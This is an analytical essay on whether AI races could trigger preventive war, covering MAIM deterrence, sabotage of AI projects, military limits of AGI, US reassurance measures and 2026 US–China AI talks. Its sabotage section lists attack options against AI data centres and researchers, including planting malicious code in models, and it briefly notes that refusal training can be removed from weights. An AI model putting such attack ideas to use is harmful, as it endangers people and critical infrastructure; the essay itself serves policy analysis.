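| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and does not risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply a 17 per cent chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one researcher's judgement, but they show that someone can find the logic fairly convincing and still think the regime will probably not come about.

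Delaney also separates predicting that rivals will behave this way from recommending that governments encourage it. Whether MAIM is desirable depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much the extra time would help researchers make AI safe, and how one compares a future shared with China to one the United States dominates.

China could begin with cyberattacks on training runs, or secretly hire criminals to cut a data centre's cables. It could assassinate leading researchers, or fire conventional missiles at data centres and power plants. At the extreme, it could use tactical nuclear weapons, or explode nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the country. Delaney thinks the likelihood of an attack falls sharply as its severity rises.

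### Could a rival see the threshold coming?

A state can threaten to retaliate for a nuclear strike because a strike is a distinct event, but AI improves gradually. The United States could add chips and enlarge its training runs a little at a time, without ever giving China an obvious moment to act. The start of self-improvement is the most natural red line, but AI already does part of AI research, and nobody can say when the line was crossed.

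The lack of a clear threshold in AI progress may make an attack less likely. Levy, a political scientist who studies preventive war, finds that limited shifts in power are most likely to provoke preventive action when they cross an important military threshold. The clearest example is a state acquiring nuclear weapons. A government would have a much weaker case to its own generals for a dangerous attack if a rival's new model were only somewhat better than the last one.

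Delaney replies that deterrence can work without a precise red line. NATO has never specified exactly what a Russian aircraft must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if nobody ever fired. China could also show where its limits were by starting with minor sabotage and escalating.

But sabotage sends a message only if the victim recognises it. Engineers might take a corrupted training run for an ordinary fault. If China made its responsibility obvious, it would lose the deniability that makes sabotage safer than an open attack.

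Whether China would act first also depends on how fast AI progresses. If an intelligence explosion took only days, China might not notice until it was too late. If it took many years, China could probably keep up and would have no decisive strategic advantage to fear. In between, if it took months or years, Delaney thinks China would have time to react. Delaney also expects American companies' security to be too weak to keep out Chinese spies.

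China could still misjudge what it saw. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Even a government with perfect knowledge of a model would not know from that alone how the model would affect the balance of power. Players in RAND's policy exercise *Infinite Potential* faced a similar difficulty. They received intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese plan to reach AGI within 12 months, then learned that an American company said it had reached AGI and wanted government support. The players stressed that the government needed more capacity of its own to understand frontier AI in both countries.

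A complacent government might do nothing until it was too late, while a frightened one might attack a project that was never going to produce DSA. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that AGI would run into the same obstacles that already make decisive victory between great powers difficult. If policymakers agree, it concludes, preventive war over AGI "should be unlikely". But the heads of AI companies are telling those policymakers something different, and a government in Beijing that takes Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen seriously has more reason to be afraid.

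### Would sabotage buy enough time?

Sabotage shortens the model lead by as long as it delays the leader. A six-month delay, Delaney's benchmark, would more than erase a three-month lead but would leave 18 months of a two-year lead. To close the longer lead, the rival would have to attack repeatedly, against defences that would presumably improve each time.

If successful sabotage delays the leader by more than its lead, the rival moves into first place, and the former leader then has the same reason to sabotage the rival. Delaney expects that a China worried enough to attack would probably also agree to limit its own AI in return for an American slowdown. Each side would then need to verify that the other was complying, because a secret project could win the race while everyone else kept to the limits.

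The leader's weak point is its hardware. Companies train their largest models at a small number of sites, which an attacker can find and damage. Researchers could continue in hardened underground data centres or spread the training over many locations, but this would be slow and expensive, and would give the rival time to catch up. But even after losing a data centre, the leader's researchers would still have their methods, and probably copies of the model weights, when new chips arrived.

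Delaney suggests a subtler attack, in which China could hide malicious code in an American model or simply claim to have done so. American commanders might then refuse to rely on the model for sensitive military work. The United States would keep its lead in models but take longer to field forces that use them, so its advantage in fielded forces would shrink.

Such threats are hard to make believable, for the reason Fearon gave in his account of private information. A saboteur that proved it had access to a data centre would show the defenders what to repair. If it kept its methods secret, the leading state could dismiss the threat as a bluff. Delaney notes that China has a history of issuing "final warnings" with little consequence, and that American leaders might wrongly assume such a threat was another one.

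High-altitude nuclear explosions would avoid most of these difficulties and might set AI development back by years. But an attacker who used them would be starting a nuclear war, which MAIM is supposed to prevent.

### Would sabotage escalate?

States already carry out cyberattacks on one another without going to war, so the mildest forms of sabotage might not escalate. A gradual campaign would also leave time to negotiate between steps.

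Missile strikes would be far more dangerous. Nuclear-armed rivals have never fought a major direct war, and Delaney thinks China would expect fierce retaliation for an attack on American soil. Data centres used for AI may also serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces, so Washington could easily mistake an attack on an AI project for the start of a wider war.

Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 is weak evidence about whether China would bomb a data centre in Virginia in peacetime. Iran has no nuclear weapons, the sites were not on American territory, and Iran was already fighting the United States. The attack fits better with Delaney's suggestion that strikes on AI facilities would seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

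MAIM also works only if the country whose AI project is attacked backs down. Americans care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and a president could present a slowdown as a safety measure instead of a surrender. But leaders often fear looking weak, and some might see a DSA as worth the risk. If China expected the United States to fight back, it would be less likely to attack, and the deterrent would be much weaker.

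### How likely is a preventive attack?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) compared three scenarios in which competition over AGI might lead to preventive war. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms. They also thought that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reached the same conclusions.

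Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes an analysis based on four variables: the size and character of the expected shift in power (Δ and T in the simple model), the cost of preventive action (c), how well preventive action would work, and whether leaders regard conflict with the rival as inevitable.

The simple model assumes that a war settles the matter permanently, but a real strike might only delay the leader's edge. The attacker would then have gone to war for a few months' relief and would face an angry opponent afterward. That possibility makes an attack less attractive than the threshold of 0.08 suggests.

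Burdette and Demelash's second conclusion seems to conflict with the model, in which the rival attacks far more readily than the leader. But that result assumes that war costs both sides the same. If the leader's edge cut its own cost of war from 0.2 to 0.05, the leader would attack once Δ exceeded 0.28 instead of 0.43. The rival's threshold would rise towards 0.48 if the rival expected generous treatment. The leader would also have seen its technology work, whereas the rival would have to act on a forecast. Some of the states that threatened the leader's monopoly might also have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

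*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, gives a more worrying assessment. It argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before any state builds superintelligence. The two assessments are closer than they sound, since even a chance of a few per cent would be alarming if the war were nuclear.

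According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting reward for getting there first. Clark points out that experts who persuade governments that AI will be immensely powerful may therefore make war more likely, though keeping governments ignorant is not an attractive alternative. If AI instead spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, governments will feel they have time to catch up, and the danger will be lower.

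Burdette and Demelash propose making an attack harder by building dispersed, hardened data centres with backups. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also give priority to resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. By contrast, Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should favour remote data centres, which a rival could sabotage with less loss of life. Delaney also suggests that they should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to be able to see into a project and disrupt it without missiles.

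Protecting the data centres would also take years. A rival that feared the project would have a reason to attack before the protections were finished, because attacking later would be harder.

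## The case that the advantage would be limited and would fade

A rival has reason to sabotage an AI project only if it believes the finished AI could lead to its defeat. Many scholars of war doubt that AI could do this. They accept that advanced AI would strengthen an army but expect enemies to adapt. They also point out that wars depend on factories, trained people and politics, which a better model does not immediately change.

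### Why a cleverer side can still lose

In his Perry World House paper on AGI and war, the political scientist Alex Weisiger considers two advantages that AGI might have over human commanders. It could make better decisions and make them faster.

Better decisions give only a limited advantage against a competent enemy, because such an enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can advance in the north or the south, and succeeds only if the defender's reserves are in the other place. If the defender positions them by tossing a coin, a method game theorists call a mixed strategy, the attacker will succeed half the time, however intelligent it is. A superintelligent attacker could improve its odds only by discovering where the reserves are or finding a third way to attack.

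Even brilliant plans involve luck. In 1940 the German army drew Allied forces into the Low Countries and sent its main force through the Ardennes, and France fell within weeks. But if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger argues that an AGI might identify the best gamble available but could not remove the risk. The first military AGI would probably also have blind spots, as existing AI does, and an enemy would have a strong reason to look for them.

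The argument from speed is harder to dismiss. Weisiger grants that AGI-controlled drone swarms might overwhelm local defences, and that constant surveillance might make the battlefield transparent. Well-prepared defenders usually defeat attacks by dispersing, hiding and giving up ground to gain time, and those methods might then stop working.

Weisiger answers that armies find countermeasures, as both sides have in Ukraine. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, explained that most drones there needed a radio link to a human pilot, so both sides jammed it. Drone makers responded with fibre-optic cables and with software that lets a drone steer itself. Soldiers also hang nets to catch drones, a defence that needs no AI.

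Any weapon that gives one side a large advantage becomes the other side's main target. Few machines would survive long against a well-armed enemy, so the leader would have to keep replacing them, and its factory output would limit what its AI could achieve. Weisiger expects AGI to give an army a huge advantage over a backward opponent but a smaller one over an advanced military. Much of the gain in speed would come from AI weaker than AGI, which an advanced rival would probably have too.

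Defenders would also benefit from advanced AI. Weisiger expects well-supplied positions that use it to become even harder to capture. If so, the leader would find it easier to hold its own territory than to take a rival's, and the rival would have less to fear.

Winning battles does not guarantee the political result either. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq, yet could not impose the form of government it wanted. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that strategic air power failed again in the war on Iran, even with help from AI. That war tested today's AI, not AGI, but Iran was also much weaker than China or Russia and had no nuclear weapons. Fearon, in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects a nuclear-armed opponent's threat of retaliation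 to survive AGI.

### Numbers, deception, command and cyber defence

Burdette and colleagues at RAND examined these limits more systematically in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (2026). They divided warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

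On the first, they expect AI to favour quantity. They use Lanchester's square law, a model of attrition from the First World War, in which

fighting strength = quality of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

Numbers count twice because a larger force has more weapons firing and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives the example of 300 superb fighter jets against 950 cheap drones. If each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, the jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500. The drones win with about 300 left.

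The nine-to-one ratio comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang. The RAND researchers think this is about the largest advantage in quality a state can have over a sophisticated opponent. Under the square law, a threefold advantage in numbers offsets it.

AI makes it cheaper to field large numbers of aircraft, because an aircraft without a pilot needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and nobody has to spend years learning to fly it. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter in the class of the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that price ratio, the side with cheap aircraft could overcome any quality advantage below about 22 to one (4.7²) and still spend less than its enemy. If the leader used better AI to double the quality of its aircraft, the rival could compensate by building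 41 per cent more of its own.

The square law assumes that all the aircraft can fight at once. If the leader has longer-range missiles and can destroy a swarm piece by piece, numbers count for less. The leader can also build cheap drones, but the contest would then depend heavily on manufacturing, and the state with the best AI models may not have the most factories.

Strategists disagree more sharply about whether AI will make it easier to hide or to find an enemy. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) quotes Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril, who predicted that a world full of sensors would make hiding "far more difficult, if not impossible". Geist and Blumenthal (2019) had argued the opposite in *Military Deception*, writing that "technologies of misdirection are winning". American officials seem to share their concern. Tucker (2026),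 in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that officials find the information environment much less transparent than in the past and expect AI to make it worse.

The RAND study argues that hiders would have the advantage. It describes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic and move troops when no satellite was overhead. They might also reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. If an army hides 20 missile batteries among 180 decoys that enemy sensors cannot tell apart from them, the enemy must hit all 200 targets to be sure of destroying the batteries, and a decoy may cost far less than the missile that destroys it.

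One of RAND's reasons is that combining data from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. This reason is weaker than it sounds, because computers often find good enough answers to such problems. The stronger reason is that even a superintelligence cannot analyse information it does not have. If a decoy gives off the same signals as a real battery, more intelligence will not help to tell them apart, although a new kind of sensor might.

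The RAND researchers think armies will keep mission command, in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, rather than put a single AI in charge of a whole army or let swarms decide everything for themselves. However intelligent both become, units at the front will know things that headquarters does not, and vice versa.

In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) thinks that AGI could push war beyond the speed of human thought and that victory would then depend on commanders' intent, AI literacy and military education. This is compatible with RAND's view, since officers who cannot follow the fighting must make their intentions clear beforehand. Educating such officers takes years, so a state with a six-month lead would have to start long before it had the model.

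In cyberwarfare, the attacker needs to find only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect everything. The RAND researchers think AI could reduce this imbalance by writing software with far fewer flaws. But an attacker that gained control of the defender's AI security system could use it to access the whole network.

Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts that AI will help attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. A lead of a few months could fall entirely within the period that favours attackers, before the rival has repaired its old software. Weisiger also thinks cyberwarfare is the field where AGI is most likely to outperform people. But the most critical systems often have no connection to outside networks. Attackers have sometimes reached such systems with infected USB drives, but they cannot count on doing so.

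RAND advises the American military to use AI for mass, deception, mission command and cyber resilience. That would be a large change for armed forces that have long preferred small numbers of very expensive weapons. The Pentagon would have to accept losing many drones and resist adding costly features to each one. RAND concludes that the advantage might go to the side that manages this transition best, even if its rival has better algorithms.

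### Why the inventor may not gain the most

The political scientist Michael Horowitz offers a general explanation for this pattern, called adoption-capacity theory. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), he argues that to adopt a new way of fighting, a state needs the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Innovations that require a lot of money and reorganisation spread slowly, and some states never adopt them. Nuclear weapons require a lot of money but relatively little reorganisation.

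Aircraft carriers demand both. The British navy, then the best in the world at using battleships, invented the carrier in 1918. It first expected carriers to support battleships by launching aircraft to spot targets. The American and Japanese navies instead used the carrier as a mobile airfield, which transformed naval warfare, and they overtook Britain.

Most other navies never copied aircraft carriers. Far more countries chose to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A state that fell behind in military AI might also find it cheaper to counter the leader's forces than to imitate them.

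Horowitz applied the theory to narrow AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). If military AI remains similar to commercial AI, it should spread quickly, and the first state to use it will struggle to stay ahead. Rivals can copy much of a public model's ability by studying its answers, as Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*. But if the most important uses come from secret military research or need more computing power than most states can afford, the first mover will keep its advantage for longer.

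Slow adoption holds back followers as well as leaders, so adoption-capacity theory does not show that every edge fades quickly. A leader that reorganised quickly could stay ahead for years. But the state with the best model may not be the one that reorganises fastest. Suppose the leader gets a model six months before its rival but needs 30 months to field forces that use it, while the rival needs only 18. The rival's forces would be ready in month 24, six months before the leader's.

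Horowitz thinks leading militaries are especially prone to such delays, because officers find it hard to argue for disruptive change in a force that already considers itself the best. The leader could also lose its advantage through accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries well prepared for recurring AI accidents, misuse and disruption could outperform the country that took the early lead.

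### How far ahead would a state have to be?

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. Supporters of a race seem to assume that AI at some level would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the leader might instead need a very wide margin, such as level 30 against level 15, in which case reaching AGI first would not be enough.

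They give several reasons to think such a margin would be hard to achieve. Military strength depends largely on having many of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics may prevent AI from building them quickly. If extra data and computing power bring diminishing returns, the leader needs more of both for each new advance, while the follower can learn from the leader's models.

The follower can also steal the leader's models. On a five-level security scale, a company at level five can withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and that they could not reach level four or five with a few months' work. A rival that stole a model could jump from capability level 15 to level 30 at once, if it had the skill and computing power to use the model.

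Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider these arguments conclusive. AI might discover much more efficient training methods, which could let the leader escape diminishing returns, and it might also help companies protect their models.

### What if weapons research speeds up?

Most of the evidence for friction and adaptation comes from wars in which people designed both the weapons and the countermeasures. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military progress into a few years. An army that can adapt to a new type of drone might not keep up with a new generation of weapons every few months.

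In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI compares the present to the start of the Cold War, when several powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink their security. The rethinking took decades, and the world still had close calls and needed a lot of luck. Governments might have much less time to adjust to AI.

Very fast weapons research would weaken several of the sceptics' arguments. In the example of the coin-tossing defender, the attacker might invent a third way to attack. RAND's limit of nine to one might not apply between forces whose technology was decades apart. If the leader's aircraft were 100 times as lethal, the rival would need ten times as many to match them. Even if each of the leader's aircraft cost 4.7 times as much as the rival's, the rival would have to spend more than twice as much in total. Robot factories might also give the leader greater numbers.

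Faster research would not make a conquered population accept foreign rule, and officers would still need time to learn to use unfamiliar weapons.

The reply also requires research, testing and production all to speed up about 40-fold if a six-month lead is to yield a 20-year gap. With a twofold speed-up, like METR's estimate for AI research, the gap would be only a year, and armies have often coped with enemies a year ahead. The sceptics' case is weakest for hacking, deception and planning, where a better model could help at once without new factories.

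Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum respond differently to the prospect of an intelligence explosion. They argue that a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its AI, and that very rapid, less cautious development makes losing control more likely. This is a good reason not to want such a lead, but it does not show that the lead would be small. A rival would have to fear both the leader and the leader's AI, so the argument would hardly reassure it.

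## The case that the leader could make its advantage safe

The leader could also try to reassure its rivals. In the simple model of preventive war, a rival that expects generous treatment tolerates a far larger shift in power than one that expects the harshest treatment. If that is roughly right, the leader's conduct could decide whether its rivals panic. But the commitment problem makes any promise of restraint hard to believe.

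### How a promise could become believable

Patell and Guest define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other states, even with AI that would make doing so easy. The United States could still use AI to outgrow and out-innovate its adversaries. They argue that restraint is in the United States' own interest, because a preventive war would do it great harm even if it won. This holds as long as avoiding that war matters more to the United States than being able to crush a rival such as China or Russia. During the Cold War, Washington sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

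Adversaries may not distinguish between American AI companies and the American government. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The government might therefore have to reassure rivals about models it does not own.

Game theorists call a bare promise cheap talk, since an aggressive government would make the same promise. A costly signal is more informative. Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of costly signal, according to when the leader bears the cost and whether that cost depends on how the leader later behaves.

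| Signal | When the leader pays | Does later conduct matter? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, once or repeatedly | No | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets left with a third party |

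Their mathematical model shows why the leader's later conduct matters so much. The rival does not know whether the leader is restrained or aggressive, and it decides whether to attack after seeing the leader's signal. If it holds back, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose the leader would lose 10 in a war, and dominance would be worth 100 to an aggressive leader but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained leader would accept a sunk cost of up to 10 to avoid the war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 110, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate. It will match any sum a restrained leader is willing to spend, so the rival learns nothing from sunk costs or, for the same reason, from instalment costs.

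A penalty for breaking the promise works better. A restrained leader can agree to a very large penalty because it will never incur it. If an aggressive leader gains 100 by breaking its promise, a penalty of 30 still leaves it 70 ahead, but a penalty of more than 100 makes it better off keeping its word. The rival can then rely on the promise even though it still cannot tell which kind of leader it faces.

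Patell and Guest identify two problems that make such a penalty hard to arrange. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gains from dominance could dwarf any penalty that seems large today. A sum that would hurt the United States now might be trivial after an AI-driven economic boom. The country's reputation abroad would also matter less, and American voters might not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States gained by it.

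The other is the type shift problem, in which leaders and their aims change. A rival may trust the current president and still worry about the next one. It may also suspect that current leaders will become more aggressive as dominance comes within reach, since no official has ever held that much power. Regular diplomacy helps a little because it gives the rival fresh evidence of what American leaders want.

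### What the United States could do

Some of Patell and Guest's measures need no new technology. AI companies publish model specifications, which set out how their systems should behave, and these could tell the systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. The government could then require audits of any model from which someone had removed that rule. This would be a weak signal, because training does not always make a model follow its specification.

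Congress could also take more control over the use of force. American law requires a president who starts hostilities without authorisation to report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days, but past administrations have argued that some operations did not count as hostilities. Under a stronger law, a president who wanted to exploit a DSA would have to defy Congress openly. The wording would matter a great deal, because an AI-run first strike might involve no troops and be over in a day. A bill from 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. Congress would also have to close the exceptions that let a president conceal covert action from most of its members.

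A more radical measure is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that the leader loses if it breaks its promise. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave the chips there indefinitely because it could still use them, whereas a deposit with a fixed return date would leave the leader free to attack once it got its property back. The United States might also try to recover the chips by force, but it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time.

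Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the option of trampling. One is an "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. The weapon would need to identify an attack reliably, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A geographical limit would be simpler, because a missile designed to disable itself on entering an adversary's airspace would only have to track its own location. But such a missile could not retaliate against that adversary, so the United States could hardly put this limit on the forces it relies on for nuclear deterrence.

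Guarantees about the AI itself are harder still. Developers could leave out dangerous capabilities or train a model to refuse requests to use them, but anyone with the model's weights can undo that training at little expense. A model might also help invent a civilian technology that turned out to have military uses, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept the more drastic measures today. They propose those measures for a crisis in which preventive war already seems close.

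### Why a passing advantage makes reassurance easier

The task is hardest if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a DSA and abuse it. A real government would probably be unsure whether a DSA is possible, whether the United States is about to get one, and whether Washington would abuse it.

Suppose that being trampled would be 12 times as bad for the rival as a preventive war. The rival would then attack if it put the risk of being trampled above one in 12, or about 8 per cent. A rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) and sees a 40 per cent chance of abuse will attack unless that estimate falls to 8 per cent. Another rival might give even odds that a DSA is possible and, if so, even odds that the United States will get one. With the same 40 per cent estimate of abuse, its overall risk of being trampled is 10 per cent, and it will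 hold back if its estimate of abuse falls to just under 33 per cent. If the preventive war might become nuclear, the rival would tolerate a higher risk and need less reassurance.

Patell and Guest add that a rival might expect to catch up in AI or gain some other advantage, in which case the leader's commitments have to hold only until that happens. The earlier bargaining example can show how much this helps. Suppose the leader can credibly promise the rival a share throughout, instead of taking the whole prize while its edge lasts. With the same numbers, the rival will wait if it expects at least the following share.

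| Length of the edge | Share the leader must credibly promise |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 periods | None |
| 3 periods | 1% |
| 5 periods | 11% |
| 10 periods | 18% |
| Permanent | 22% |

A short advantage also leaves less time for the presidency to change hands. If a rival thought that each American president had a 90 per cent chance of keeping the promise, it would put the risk of a broken promise at 10 per cent over one presidency and 27 per cent over three.

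These figures assume that the leader will not attack as its edge runs out. Patell and Guest's model allows for an aggressive leader that also fears what will happen if its rival catches up. If that fear is worth 20 on the scale used above, the penalty for breaking the promise must exceed 120 instead of 100. A rival that expects a short edge therefore needs less reassurance overall, but it may need the most just before the edge ends.

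### Protection, punishment and reassurance

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND treats reassurance as one of three ways to avert an attack on an AI project. The leader can protect the project so well that an attack would probably fail, which strategists call denial. It can also threaten to punish the attacker, or offer reassurance and rewards that make peace more attractive.

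Protection, threats of punishment and reassurance all have weaknesses. Protection is expensive, the leader pays for most of it in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. A threat of punishment should deter a missile strike, but it may not deter sabotage that the attacker expects to hide. A threat to retaliate only against the attacker's own AI industry might also fail, because a state that is losing the race could gladly accept damage on both sides. Reassurance has to overcome the leader's reputation, and suspicious rivals will judge the leader more by its actions than its words. Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue only as long as the other side behaves well.

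The three approaches can also conflict. A state cannot make its data centres as safe as possible while leaving them exposed to reassure its rivals. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion, but it makes the rival more capable. Mueller therefore favours steps that help in one way without doing harm in another, such as backup facilities and better methods of tracing cyberattacks. He also advises the leader not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, but admits that the American government has little control over such claims because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to exaggerate.

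Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy relies mainly on protection, and does not aim to win the race to AGI or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry able to survive an attack and develop ways to counter the new forces that rivals build with AI, so that its leaders had as many options as possible however the race turned out. The strategy has the great advantage of not depending on trust. But a rival that feared an American DSA would have no less to fear after the United States had protected its data centres, and would only find sabotage harder.

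In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, proposes combining protection with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, the opposite of the threat behind MAIM. The United States would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so as not to look as if it meant to subjugate others. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he would add better intelligence on China's progress, continued investment in American AI and, above all, resilience throughout society, from cybersecurity to disaster recovery.

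Mazarr thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Mutual assured destruction discouraged first strikes, whereas MAIM would have both sides constantly ready to launch one. He wants each country to be sure it could absorb an AI-enabled attack and retaliate.

Mazarr's plan depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, and sooner in some fields than in others, so that neither side faces a sudden and complete defeat. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition this way too. A speed-up like the one METR measured would be consistent with gradual arrival, but an intelligence explosion lasting a few months would not. Mazarr accepts that a single dramatic threshold could change both governments' calculations.

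### The case for détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, a Hoover Institution working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) calls for a US–China détente based on AI arms control. The Soviet Union would not discuss arms limits until it had caught up with the United States in strategic forces, but Ferguson thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable to an American attack.

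He also thinks the United States cannot afford an arms race. It has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024, and in June 2026 it could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz by force at an acceptable cost. He proposes that the two countries use their joint lead in AI to stop the spread of models as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found serious flaws that had gone unnoticed for years in widely used software.

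Ferguson fears that China might otherwise move against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. China might not need to invade, since it could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the United States to resist. This would be an attack on the chip supply behind the American lead rather than on an American laboratory. But Xi Jinping warmly welcomed Donald Trump in Shenzhen in November, about seven months after Mythos appeared, which counts somewhat against Ferguson's more urgent warnings.

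### Objections to restraint

Many specialists doubt that anyone could verify such commitments. In the same collection as Mueller, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look alike and inspections would expose valuable secrets. An AI inspector might need to see the algorithms, the training data and how the armed forces use the system, whereas a nuclear inspector can visit a power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that gives military AI distinct hardware or other identifying marks. This would make military AI easier to recognise, but it would not reveal how the leader meant to use it.

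Patell and Guest accept much of this objection. To believe a foreclosure guarantee, a rival would have to check every powerful system it knew about and make sure there were no secret ones. That might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Escrow would avoid part of the problem, because a rival could count chips in a third country without inspecting the models that ran on them. Some signals could also backfire. If Washington announced new limits on secret AI-derived weapons, its rivals might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

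Restraint might also waste the benefits of leading. Patell and Guest ask the United States to give up only the ability to trample, but it could lose more than that. An AI that refused to help with any research of possible military use would be less useful to science and industry. Rivals might use the negotiations to demand further concessions. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2026) reject any deal that trades access to advanced chips for Chinese safety commitments, and they consider a broad détente in AI "neither realistic nor desirable".

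The United States would give up little by promising not to use a DSA unless one is possible, in which case rivals would also have the most reason to doubt the promise. Restraint seems most useful when a rival fears a DSA that American leaders do not expect to have, because those leaders can then offer strong guarantees without expecting to give up much.

### What US–China talks produced in 2026

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI on 14 May 2024, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Carnegie Endowment analysts say the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

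Talks resumed after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would agree on practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and that China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a government dialogue. The United States had also eased controls on some AI chips, including Nvidia's H200, while China suspended its export controls on rare earths until November, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*.

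During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two sides formally established the dialogue and planned another round for November (for the American account, see Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's state news agency confirmed that they also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). This channel could be the most useful result, because if a training run failed or an AI agent broke into a government network, the victim could ask whether the other side was responsible before deciding how to respond.

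Trump and Xi agreed at their November meeting in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This might reduce the risk of an accidental attack, but it would do little to ease the fear of trampling, because a human could approve a disarming strike. Trump also spoke against global regulation of AI at the summit, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

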